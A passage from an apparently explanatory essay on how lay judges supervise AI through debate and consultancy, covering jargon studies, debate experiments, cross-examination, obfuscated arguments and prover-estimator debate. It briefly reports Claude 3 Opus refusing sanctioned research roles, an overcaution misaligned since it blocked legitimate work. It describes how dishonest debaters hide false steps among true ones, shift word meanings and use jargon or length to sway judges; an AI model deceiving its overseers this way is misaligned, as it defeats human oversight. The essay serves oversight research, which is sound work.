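More recent work casts doubt on how general the effect is. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text and varied how much jargon it contained. They asked how much readers agreed with it, how certain they were and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Avoiding jargon did not produce the harmful effects that earlier studies had reported, and it improved readers' opinion of the author's honesty and goodwill.

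Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, had 1,467 people read four short research summaries. They trusted easier summaries no more than harder ones, but a more scientific writing style increased their trust. The study measured trust rather than readers' confidence in their own verdicts, so it bears less directly on judging.

Both studies were many times larger than the ones on climate change and health journalism. The difference is possibly because each student in the 2021 study read both plain and technical texts, which may have drawn attention to the contrast. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Salzmann and colleagues found an effect among 179 people who each watched only plain or only technical animated summaries of research. Those who saw the plain ones found the research more credible and felt better able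 to evaluate it. The amount of jargon may matter too. Fick and colleagues looked for a middle ground, in which a text becomes easier to understand without making its subject seem easy.

Plain wording can evidently inflate a reader's confidence, but the 2025 jargon study gives good reason to doubt that it always does. None of these experiments shows whether readers of plain text gave worse verdicts.

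### How agreement, accuracy and calibration can move apart

An invented example shows why agreement is a poor guide. Suppose a judge reads 100 sound arguments and 100 unsound ones, and accepts or rejects each. In the technical versions, she accepts 50 of the sound arguments and 30 of the unsound ones. She is right about those 50 and about the 70 unsound arguments she rejects, so her accuracy is 60%. She also reports 60% confidence every time, so she is well calibrated overall.

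Now suppose that someone rewrites the arguments in plain words and her confidence rises to 80%. What happens to her accuracy depends on the rewriting. If it states the assumptions behind each argument, she may find more of the flaws. If it leaves them out, as in "The drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points", she may miss flaws that the technical version at least hinted at. The last column gives the Brier score, for which lower is better:

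| Version | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Agreement | Accuracy | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 50 | 30 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Plain, assumptions stated | 70 | 40 | 55% | 65% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Plain, assumptions left out | 60 | 50 | 55% | 55% | 80% | 0.31 |

Both plain versions raise agreement from 40% to 55%. They would look equally persuasive in a study that measured only agreement, even though one makes the judge more accurate and the other less accurate.

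The lay judge's calibration gets worse in both cases. Even when the assumptions are written out, she is 80% sure but right only 65% of the time. This gives her the same Brier score as someone who reports 50% on every question, even though she has become better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

The mix of arguments matters as well. If a share s of them is sound, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = s \times (\text{rise in sound accepted}) - (1 - s) \times (\text{rise in unsound accepted})$$

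where each rise is in percentage points. With equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, stating the assumptions gains 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If only a quarter of the arguments are sound, the same rewriting gives 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5 points, and her accuracy falls from 65% to 62.5%. A rewriting that helps her supervise a model that is right half the time could therefore hurt when the model is usually wrong.

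In a debate, the judge compares two arguments, so a general tendency to accept plain text favors neither side if both write plainly, though it could still make her too sure of her choice. In consultancy, she hears only one side, so nothing offsets the tendency.

### When a judge should defer

A lay judge who can't be confident in her own verdict can ask an expert. Whether she should depends on what a mistake would cost, what the expert charges, and how often she and the expert are each right. Continuing the invented example, suppose a wrong verdict costs $1,000, and an expert charges $200 and is right 95% of the time. Asking the expert costs $250 on average, which is the $200 fee plus $50 for the 5% chance of a wrong verdict. The judge should therefore decide for herself only if she has more than a 75% chance of being right.

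The judge is 60% confident when she reads the technical versions, so she asks the expert. When she reads the plain versions, she is 80% confident and decides alone, expecting to lose $200 on average. But she is right at most 65% of the time, so her average loss is at least $350. Her judgment is better with the plain versions, but she ends up worse off because she no longer asks for help.

Scharrer and colleagues argue that non-experts facing a scientific claim should often rely on an expert they judge competent and credible instead of evaluating the claim themselves. People may need encouragement to do this. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reports that people do not revise their beliefs more in response to expert economists than to the general public, although they usually should. Making them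 feel ignorant made them more receptive to the economists. A hard-to-read text may have a similar benefit, though it could also send the judge to an expert over a question she could have settled herself.

However, refusing to defer is not always a mistake. *Deference, distrust and delegation* (2014) discusses parents deciding whether to vaccinate their babies, and questions whether non-experts who don't follow expert advice are always the ones at fault. Experts also have to give people reason to trust them. For example, a judge might reasonably hesitate to rely on a statistician whose employer sells the blood-pressure drug, and look for one with no stake in it.

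Deferring is harder still when the argument comes from an AI system. If the judge deferred to the most knowledgeable system, nobody would be supervising it, and in a debate the two systems give different answers. She can refer the question to a human specialist if there is one. Otherwise, the closest she can come to deferring is to report that she is undecided, which the scoring in Bowman's debates allows.

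Warning judges to be careful has had mixed results. In *You'd Better Ask an Expert* (2014), students' reliance on their own decisions rose less after an easy text if they considered knowledge of the topic complex. In *Watch Out*, Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler gave 41 people fictitious health claims to read, some labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. The labels made readers more sceptical, but plain texts kept their advantage over technical ones. Salzmann and colleagues tried a video designed to counter the bias, but it did not help either.

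Testing people and telling them their scores looks more promising. Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, gave people a text of about 1,100 words on natural selection. Readers became more confident after reading it, but roughly in line with what they had learned. Warning them that the topic was complex did not change their confidence, but a test with feedback before they read improved their calibration. A supervision scheme could give judges similar practice, but it would have to use arguments with known verdicts, because the study tested knowledge of natural selection rather than the ability to find the flaw in an argument.

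### What a study has to measure

Agreement, trust and self-reported confidence can't show whether plain language helps a lay judge, because all three can rise whether her verdicts get better or worse. To test this, a study has to include both sound and unsound arguments and record how often lay judges accept each kind.

Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, used a measure that keeps a person's accuracy separate from any general tendency to answer "true":

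$$d' = z(\text{share of true statements accepted}) - z(\text{share of false statements accepted})$$

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A score of 0 means someone accepts true and false statements equally often. In the invented example, the judge scores 0.52 with the technical versions, 0.78 when the assumptions are stated and 0.25 when they are left out, even though her overall agreement is the same in the last two cases.

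Fort and Shulman had 1,019 people do either an easy or a difficult task, such as reading an article in simple or complicated words, and then judge whether 20 other statements were true. The average score was 0.98 after an easy task and 0.99 after a difficult one, so a temporary feeling of ease evidently had little effect on accuracy. But the statements had the same wording for everyone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the argument being judged is itself easier to read.

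To measure calibration as well, researchers would have to ask the judge how confident she is in each verdict. If she can consult an expert, they should also record which questions she refers, because referring a question does little good if she would have got it right anyway.

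## What sandwiching and debate experiments show

Sandwiching and debate experiments use questions with known answers, so they can show whether wording leads people to wrong verdicts, which most of the experiments on jargon and plain language couldn't. But only one of the experiments below varied jargon. The others show how well lay judges do when nobody is making the language harder on purpose, and the judges' performance depends heavily on what they lack.

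### Judges who had not read the story

In the best-known debate experiments, the judge could not read the story being debated. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, argue over hard questions about science-fiction stories and judge one another's debates. Software highlighted the debaters' exact quotations so the judge knew they were genuine.

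*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but had AI models do the arguing. It tested both people and AI models as judges, and had some judges answer without help.

| Experiment | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
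| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Adding an opponent raised people's accuracy by 10 points in both experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later tested debate on nine kinds of task, using only AI judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The judges were more accurate with debate than without help when the debaters could quote from an article that the judges couldn't see. When nothing was hidden from the judges, as in questions on mathematics or logic, debate gave them little or no advantage.

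These results provide little evidence about jargon, because the judges knew the words and lacked only facts about the plot. A quotation could show them whether a character opened a door, but a judge who didn't understand the claim that non-adherence was ignorable couldn't settle it with any quotation from the blood-pressure trial.

Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly 24 debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer. They blamed rhetoric and style for about two of these mistakes, and a confusing debate for about one. Inattentive judges and honest debaters who failed to use good evidence were much more common causes. These results are encouraging for debates in ordinary language, but the debaters had no reason to use technical jargon. The researchers say they tested only a limited kind of expertise gap.

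Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while a more persuasive lone consultant made them less accurate. If jargon is one way to persuade, this suggests that an opponent might limit its effect. But in these debates, honest debaters could persuade a judge by quoting the right passage. A debater with no such passage might rely more on sounding expert.

### Judges who lacked expertise

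Bowman and colleagues gave people questions from practice exams, some at professional level, and let them consult an AI chat assistant that often made mistakes. A separate group answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words with only five minutes to read it. On both tasks, people working with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone. They also beat their unaided scores by up to 36 points.

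The experiment was small, with five people on each task and 100 questions. The researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well without help. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four. Excluding such people makes sense because sandwiching experiments study people who lack the knowledge, but it means each result is based on four participants.

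The assistant was unreliable, but nobody had told it to argue for a wrong answer. A person who didn't know a word in an exam question could ask what it meant, then ask again in different words to see whether the answer changed. These are probably the most favorable conditions for a lay judge facing jargon, because a dishonest debater might define a term in whatever way helped its side.

Researchers at New York University tried to create a much larger gap in expertise. They showed judges with no programming experience a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs. The judges had to decide which output the code would produce, after either a debate between two AI models or a consultancy with one. This could have been an excellent test of jargon, because a non-programmer would need help with almost every line and the debaters couldn't avoid talking about the code.

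The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. They used GPT-4 Turbo in the first pilot and Claude 3 Opus in the second. On easy questions, the models argued so badly for wrong answers that lone consultants rarely fooled the judges. On harder questions, even the models defending the correct answer made too many mistakes. Claude 3 Opus also refused to help if its instructions contained any hint of misleading the judge.

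The researchers didn't treat this as evidence against debate. Testing whether debate protects people from persuasive, dishonest experts requires such an expert. Today's models are far better at programming, so a new attempt might succeed if they would argue for wrong answers.

Anyone repeating the experiment would face two other problems. When the researchers gave honest and dishonest models different instructions, the models wrote in noticeably different styles, which could have revealed the answer. The judges also had a search engine, but they visited fewer than one website per session on average. Judges may not look up a word even when they can, like the people who ignored optional definitions of "laparoscopy" and other terms.

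### Debates about unfamiliar science

The strongest evidence that debate helps people without expertise comes from Carro and colleagues. They chose ten subjects, such as mirror life and controlled nuclear fusion, and wrote pairs of statements about them, each with one true and one false. Each person picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. Another group instead questioned a single copy acting as a consultant.

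| Method | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

After a debate, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one, which is 35% of those who started out wrong. Four people, or 11% of those who started out right, switched the other way. If people had been guessing again, the two rates should have been about the same.

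In consultancy, 41% of the judges who had been wrong switched answers, as did 44% of those who had been right. The consultant could evidently change judges' minds, but it was about as good at leading them away from the truth as towards it. It also raised their confidence more than debate did, even though they became no more accurate.

The debate result is less impressive as a measure of how well people judged. With 92 judges, a score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 47% to 68%, so they may still have done little better than chance. The final gap of nine points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The evidence that debate helped comes mainly from who changed their minds and from the debate group's low starting score.

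Most of the improvement was among people who began with a mistaken view of the whole subject, such as thinking nobody had built a supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while that of people with the correct general view rose from 62% to 70%. Debate did much to correct false beliefs, but more than half of the people who started with one still chose the false statement.

Carro and colleagues didn't measure jargon, and their debates probably contained little of it. They gave each debater three turns and set a limit of 100 words per turn so that readers would stay attentive. The statements under debate often explained technical terms. One pair of statements differed on whether a supercomputer called Frontier was the world's first public "exascale" or "petascale" computer, but the true one included a definition of exascale as a billion billion calculations per second. A sample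 from the debate on supersonic aircraft reads much like a newspaper article about Concorde.

A word limit can also make a text harder, because a writer can save words by leaving out explanations. Nobody checked whether this happened. Judges answered a simple attention check, but no question tested whether they understood the arguments. The experiment therefore suggests that lay judges can learn from short, fairly plain debates about unfamiliar science, but it doesn't show what would happen if both debaters used unexplained jargon such as "non-adherence ignorable".

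The researchers also combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to the more confident judges. These groups were right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. Voting could help with jargon if different judges misunderstand different words, since someone in the group may understand each one. It would help much less if jargon led most judges to the same wrong answer.

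### A direct test of jargon

Liu and colleagues did vary jargon. Each of their 369 judges read one AI-written debate about a detective story, without seeing the story, and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One side correctly accuses a quiet guest, Fiona Duncan, and the other accuses the noisy Colonel Barrow.

In most debates, one side used one of four styles that might influence a judge without making the case stronger. That side repeatedly returned to an early piece of evidence (anchoring), reasoned fallaciously, used jargon or argued at greater length. The truthful side used each style about as often as the other side, so the researchers could separate a style's effect on the judge from the strength of the case.

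| Style | Judges | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Extra length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | 297 | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The shift is half the difference made by moving a style from one side to the other, so the full difference for jargon is about 14 points. In the researchers' statistical model, the side that spoke first won about 68% of verdicts when it used jargon and about 54% when its opponent did.

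The 95% interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the four styles combined, the whole range is above zero, so at least some of them almost certainly influenced the judges. For jargon, the range runs from a small effect in the opposite direction to a very large one in the expected direction. The jargon result is not statistically significant, which means chance could plausibly explain it.

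Jargon may still have had an effect. The estimate for jargon is close to the combined figure, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the four styles differed in strength, so a reasonable guess is that jargon works about as well as the others. But each style needs its own evidence, since extra length could sway judges even if jargon didn't.

The judges also did badly when neither side used any of the styles. In those debates, only 51% chose the guilty suspect, about the same as guessing. Whoever spoke first had a large advantage. Across the whole experiment, judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side went first and 41% when it went second.

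A judge who can't tell which case is stronger has little to go on except style and speaking order, so these judges may have been unusually easy to sway with jargon. The people who judged debates in 2023 about stories hidden from them were right 84% of the time, and they might have been harder to sway. But a judge supervising an AI system on a difficult question could easily be as uncertain as the judges here.

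Judges' confidence was not a useful guide either, since those who rated theirs at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. It was more useful in the debates about unfamiliar science, where judges, including some who went on to discuss the debate in a group, were right 61% of the time overall but 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A supervision scheme that acts only on confident verdicts might therefore work well for one kind of debate and fail for another.

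### How many judges a conclusive test would need

The interval for jargon lets us estimate how much larger the experiment should have been. It is 21.7 points wide, and dividing that by 2 × 1.96 gives a standard error (the typical random variation in the estimate) of about 5.5 points.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. For this, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error: 1.96 for the usual threshold of statistical significance, plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, so halving it takes four times as many people. If the true shift is 7.2 points, the experiment would have to grow by a factor of

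$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 5.5}{7.2}\right)^2 \approx 4.6$$

That means about 345 judges reading debates with jargon, instead of 75. By the same reasoning, the original experiment had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant result for jargon even if the true shift was 7.2 points, so its failure to find one is very weak evidence that jargon is harmless.

If the true shift is half as large, the experiment needs four times as many judges, or nearly 1,400. The shift could easily be that small, because the first estimate of an effect is often too high, and the way the researchers chose their debates may have inflated this one.

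A better experiment would add new topics as well as new judges. The 75 people in the jargon condition read 16 debates between them, all based on the same four detective stories. Testing hundreds more people on those debates would give a precise answer about those stories, but it might not hold for a dispute about medicine or economics.

### Ornamental and necessary jargon

The jargon in the detective debates was ornamental, meaning that plain words would have conveyed the same information. An investigator might call a heel mark in a carpet "impression evidence", but the judge learns no more from that phrase than from "heel mark". Necessary jargon, such as "ignorable" in the blood-pressure argument, conveys something that would take longer to say in plain words.

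A judge can safely ignore ornamental jargon, and an honest debater loses nothing by leaving it out. Banning it would do little harm if someone could reliably tell which terms were ornamental. Necessary jargon is harder to deal with, because removing a term like "ignorable" would also remove the assumption the specialist's argument depends on.

The detective experiment mainly tested whether people trust an argument more because it sounds professional. It tested much less whether they can follow an argument whose terms they don't know, because both sides opened with a plain account of the facts that judges could reread. A lay judge in a real dispute between statisticians might have no such account.

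Necessary jargon could also reduce a judge's accuracy in a way that this kind of experiment would miss. Suppose a judge is right in 70% of debates when both sides write plainly, but in only 55% when both sides use terms she doesn't understand. Her accuracy has fallen by 15 points, but neither side has gained an advantage from its vocabulary, so a measure of the shift towards the side with more jargon would be zero. To detect the drop, an experimenter would have to compare debates where both sides write plainly with debates where both sides write technically.

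The experiment may have made jargon look more dangerous than it usually is. Before showing any debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if the style moved at least one AI judge towards the side using it and moved none away. Otherwise they generated the debate again. The human judges therefore read only jargon that had already worked on an AI model, and ordinary jargon might be less persuasive.

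This selection is somewhat realistic, because training on judges' verdicts would also keep the wording that persuaded them. But the researchers told their models to use these styles and did not test whether a model would learn them from training.

The opponent also had no chance to respond to the jargon, because the researchers changed only the speeches of the side using the style to keep the comparison fair. Debate is supposed to protect the judge by letting the opponent point out that "impression evidence" just means a heel mark, or that a technical phrase hides a missing step.

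A stronger test would use a subject that requires some technical terms. It would let each side answer the other's actual words, and give some judges a plain version of the same debate. It would also test the judges' understanding, to show whether the technical version had confused them or led them to trust the wrong side.

### Judges who noticed the style

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way. The researchers explained that this meant using style or reasoning that might influence a judge, not simply taking a side. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using one of the styles had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read such a debate.

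This might mean that people who notice a trick can resist it. But the judges answered the questions after giving their verdicts, so their verdicts could also have influenced their answers. Someone who had already decided that Colonel Barrow was innocent might look back at the case against him and call it biased. To find out, researchers would have to point out the style to some judges in advance and see whether their verdicts changed.

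Noticing the style didn't make people much more accurate. Those who correctly identified which side used it named the right culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the rest. This makes sense because the truthful side used the style in about half of the debates, so a judge who distrusts an argument for its style will reject some true accusations as well as some false ones.

The same would apply to a judge who has learned to be suspicious of jargon. If an honest specialist writes "ITT null" out of habit while her dishonest opponent writes plainly, the judge will be inclined to favour the wrong side. Suspicion is more useful if it leads the judge to ask what a term means than if it leads her to vote against whoever used it.

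Jargon was also hard to notice. Of the people who read a debate containing it, 49% reported some biased arguing, the same share as among those who read a debate with none of the four styles. Only 6 of the 75 people in the jargon condition correctly identified both the style and the side using it. Extra length was easier to spot (15 of 72 people identified it). People who said they were familiar with a kind of bias did not resist it any better, so a short lesson on jargon might not protect judges.

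Focusing on the evidence seemed more useful. Of the judges who cited physical evidence to explain their choice, 77% were right, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. In the necklace story, the deciding clue was a set of heel marks in the bedroom carpet. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, while the others were right 4 times out of 16.

However, most of this advantage came from that one story, and judges hardly ever mentioned physical evidence in the two hardest stories. Paying attention to evidence also didn't seem to protect judges from the styles, since those who cited physical evidence still sided with the debater using one of the styles 69% of the time.

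### Whether AI judges can stand in for lay people

Kenton and colleagues used AI judges as stand-ins for people because AI judges are cheap and fast. A researcher can collect thousands of AI verdicts in a day, while a test with 345 human judges takes time and money. But the substitution only helps if AI judges make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where judges lacked only access to a story, both people and AI models did best with debate, worse with consultancy and worst with no help. The AI models were less accurate throughout, but a researcher who had tested only them would still have ranked the three methods correctly.

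The match was much worse for unfamiliar science. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several AI judges as well as to people:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4b, a small open model | 72% | 48% |

The AI judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate. The researchers tried to fix this by telling the models to adopt either a true or a false view of each subject. When Claude Sonnet 4 adopted a false view, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% afterwards. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who really held a false view.

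At least for that model, pretending to be wrong is evidently different from being wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved a little more like the people, with its figure rising from about 4% to 20%. The researchers also admit that their instructions may have conflicted, since they told the models to keep to the assigned view but to abandon it if the debate gave them good enough reasons.

The detective debates allow a rough comparison of jargon's effect on people and on AI judges. Liu and colleagues planned to compare the two groups but didn't carry out the analysis, though they published every verdict of the six AI judges they used for screening. By the same measure as before, the AI verdicts on the jargon debates shifted 24 points towards the side using jargon, compared with 7.2 for people.

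That comparison is unfair because the researchers kept these debates partly because of those verdicts. It shows that a debate can sway AI judges strongly without affecting people as much, but not that AI judges are more easily swayed in general.

The AI verdicts also varied widely between two versions of the same debate. In a story about a stolen trophy, five of the six models chose the guilty suspect when neither side used jargon. When the side accusing the innocent suspect used jargon, one version changed one model's verdict, while the other changed all five correct verdicts, so that every model was wrong. Both versions made the same argument from the same evidence, so the choice of words can evidently matter more than the presence of jargon. An experiment with only one technical version of each argument could therefore give a misleading result.

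AI judges have a further disadvantage in research on jargon because they have been trained on it. Even a small model that reasons too badly to follow an argument has probably been trained on many uses of "intention to treat" and "ignorable", terms a lay judge may never have seen. Telling the model to treat a term as unfamiliar is unlikely to reproduce the lay judge's confusion, since similar instructions about beliefs worked poorly.

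AI judges are still useful for choosing which debates to test on people. They are also worth studying themselves, since training could reward jargon that sways AI raters even if it would not impress people. But finding out whether lay judges can follow a technical argument requires testing lay judges.

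## Readable arguments, checkable arguments and how to train for them

A lay judge can read an argument if she understands what it says, and she can check it if she can reliably tell whether it is right. The judge who agreed that a falling object stops where the forces on it balance could read the argument about the spring but couldn't check it, because she was missing one fact of physics that an opponent could have supplied. In other plainly worded arguments, even an expert who knows the conclusion is false can't find the mistake. A computer can fully check some arguments that hardly anyone can read.

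### Words that change their meaning

Barnes and colleagues ran debates between people on puzzles like the one about the melting ice cube. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In their early free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour couldn't reliably pick the right answer.

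Some of the trouble came from phrases that the dishonest debater used in two senses. One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. An object's displacement is the amount of water it pushes aside, and the argument depends on whether "the iceberg" includes the air:

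| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | No |
| The ice and its air | No | Yes |

Neither meaning makes the whole argument work. But the debater could say he meant the ice alone if the opponent denied that the displacement increased, or the ice and its air if the opponent denied that the water would spill.

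An honest debater could point this out, but she had only 250 characters for an argument, and the judge had to keep both meanings in mind to follow her. Barnes and colleagues found that pointing it out didn't work reliably, and they expect the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts. They also couldn't tell judges to punish vagueness, because honest debaters had the same character limit and were sometimes vague too.

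A glossary wouldn't have helped, because the problem was with "the iceberg", not "displacement". Jargon offers more chances for the same trick. A specialist could defend "non-adherence ignorable" by showing that only a few people stopped taking the drug, which is what an outsider might think the phrase means. The specialist could then use the phrase in its technical sense to conclude that the drug works.

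### Cross-examination

The researchers responded by letting each debater question an earlier version of the other. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the current dispute.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether the displacement includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, she attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air counts too, she attacks the claim that the displacement increases. She may also ask several copies separately and show the judge any contradiction between their answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

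Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate over how many primes there are up to 20. The debate narrows to the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater counts five primes instead of four. He can get five by counting three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7), which counts 5 twice. Under questioning, he has to say whether "between" includes 5. In the example he says it doesn't, which leaves only 7, so the judge can see that his second count is wrong.

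People can't be copied as easily as AI systems, so the researchers had to approximate the method in their experiments. One proposal was to put debaters in teams of two. If a debater seemed to have changed his meaning, his partner, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, would answer the same question.

In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems a debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE. The researchers were hopeful about the method but thought a sufficiently evasive debater might still defeat it. Cross-examination also doesn't help with arguments in which every word is already clear.

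### Obfuscated arguments

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the step that makes it false. Arithmetic offers a simple example. If a number p is prime and greater than 2, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13. Refined versions of this test work quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, but finding the factors of such a number can be so hard that common forms of encryption depend on the difficulty.

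Suppose a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number of this kind is prime. He divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each, "No number in this range divides it." A schoolchild could understand these sentences. His opponent has run the test and knows that at least one of them is false, but she can't tell which without factoring the number. If she picks a range at random, he divides that range into ten and makes the same claim about each part.

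In the first section's example, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted, because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and in the original game a debater who can't point to a flaw loses.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, doubt that this trick would fool a careful judge, who might realise that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But they built less conspicuous versions for every physics question they were studying. In these, the debater starts with a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He asserts this claim, argues that it supports his answer, and then defends both assertions in the same way.

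This works because an arguer can hide one false statement among many true ones. To defend a false statement F, the arguer can pick a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but it is hard to know which. The arguer can split each of them in two with a similar trick, and still only one statement is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and someone who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

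The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano give two honest physics arguments that had reached about 30 steps each with less than half written out. Suppose a complete argument has 60 steps and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.99^60, or about 55%. A dishonest opponent can then say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge has no good way to tell this opponent from an honest one who says the same about an obfuscated argument.

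Removing jargon can contribute to this problem. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts reach conclusions with compact concepts, which they often trust from experience rather than from an argument a layperson could follow. Conservation of energy solves the spring problem in one line. Without it, a debater might have to track the block's speed centimetre by centimetre, in 50 readable steps that could each contain a mistake. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that an AI system's argument may be too long to write out in a form that a person can judge, even if it is short in a form that another AI could judge.

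### Prover-estimator debate

Barnes and Christiano had no solution. The best-developed proposal since then is in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). Its main change is that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw.

One debater, the prover Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator Bob, only states how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down in turn, and this continues until a person can judge the claim that remains. For this last claim, Alice scores

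$$s \times (o - p)$$

where p is Bob's probability, o is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice said that p was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob loses whatever she gains. The earlier rounds use similar scores based on whether Bob's probabilities fit together.

Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten ranges contains a factor, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time:

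$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

She does no better by saying that it is too high. If the number were prime, all ten claims would be true, and an honest Alice would gain 0.1 every time she said that 90% was too low. To beat Bob's estimates, she now has to know something he has got wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find good enough probabilities without much more computing power than Alice has. The computing power needed grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims in each step, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few pieces at each step.

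The protocol has a price, because Bob can also defeat some true arguments by doubting many of their steps a little. To rule this out, the argument must be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho \times \varepsilon$$

for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion certainly false. (This happens if exactly one step is always wrong.)

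If every available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. It could still be common, since the honest physics arguments in the earlier debates were long, unstable chains.

The result is a theorem about idealised debaters that assumes the person's final judgment is correct. A judge who misunderstands a technical term in the last claim can still give the wrong verdict. The proof also shows how hard expert arguments are to check. Three of the current authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by the way that version defined stability.

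### Proofs that only a computer can check

A formal proof is the other extreme. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to software such as Lean, in which a proof is a piece of code.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he released the proof only as millions of lines of Lean code. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than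 250,000 pages, then said he had been joking and the real figure was 60,000.

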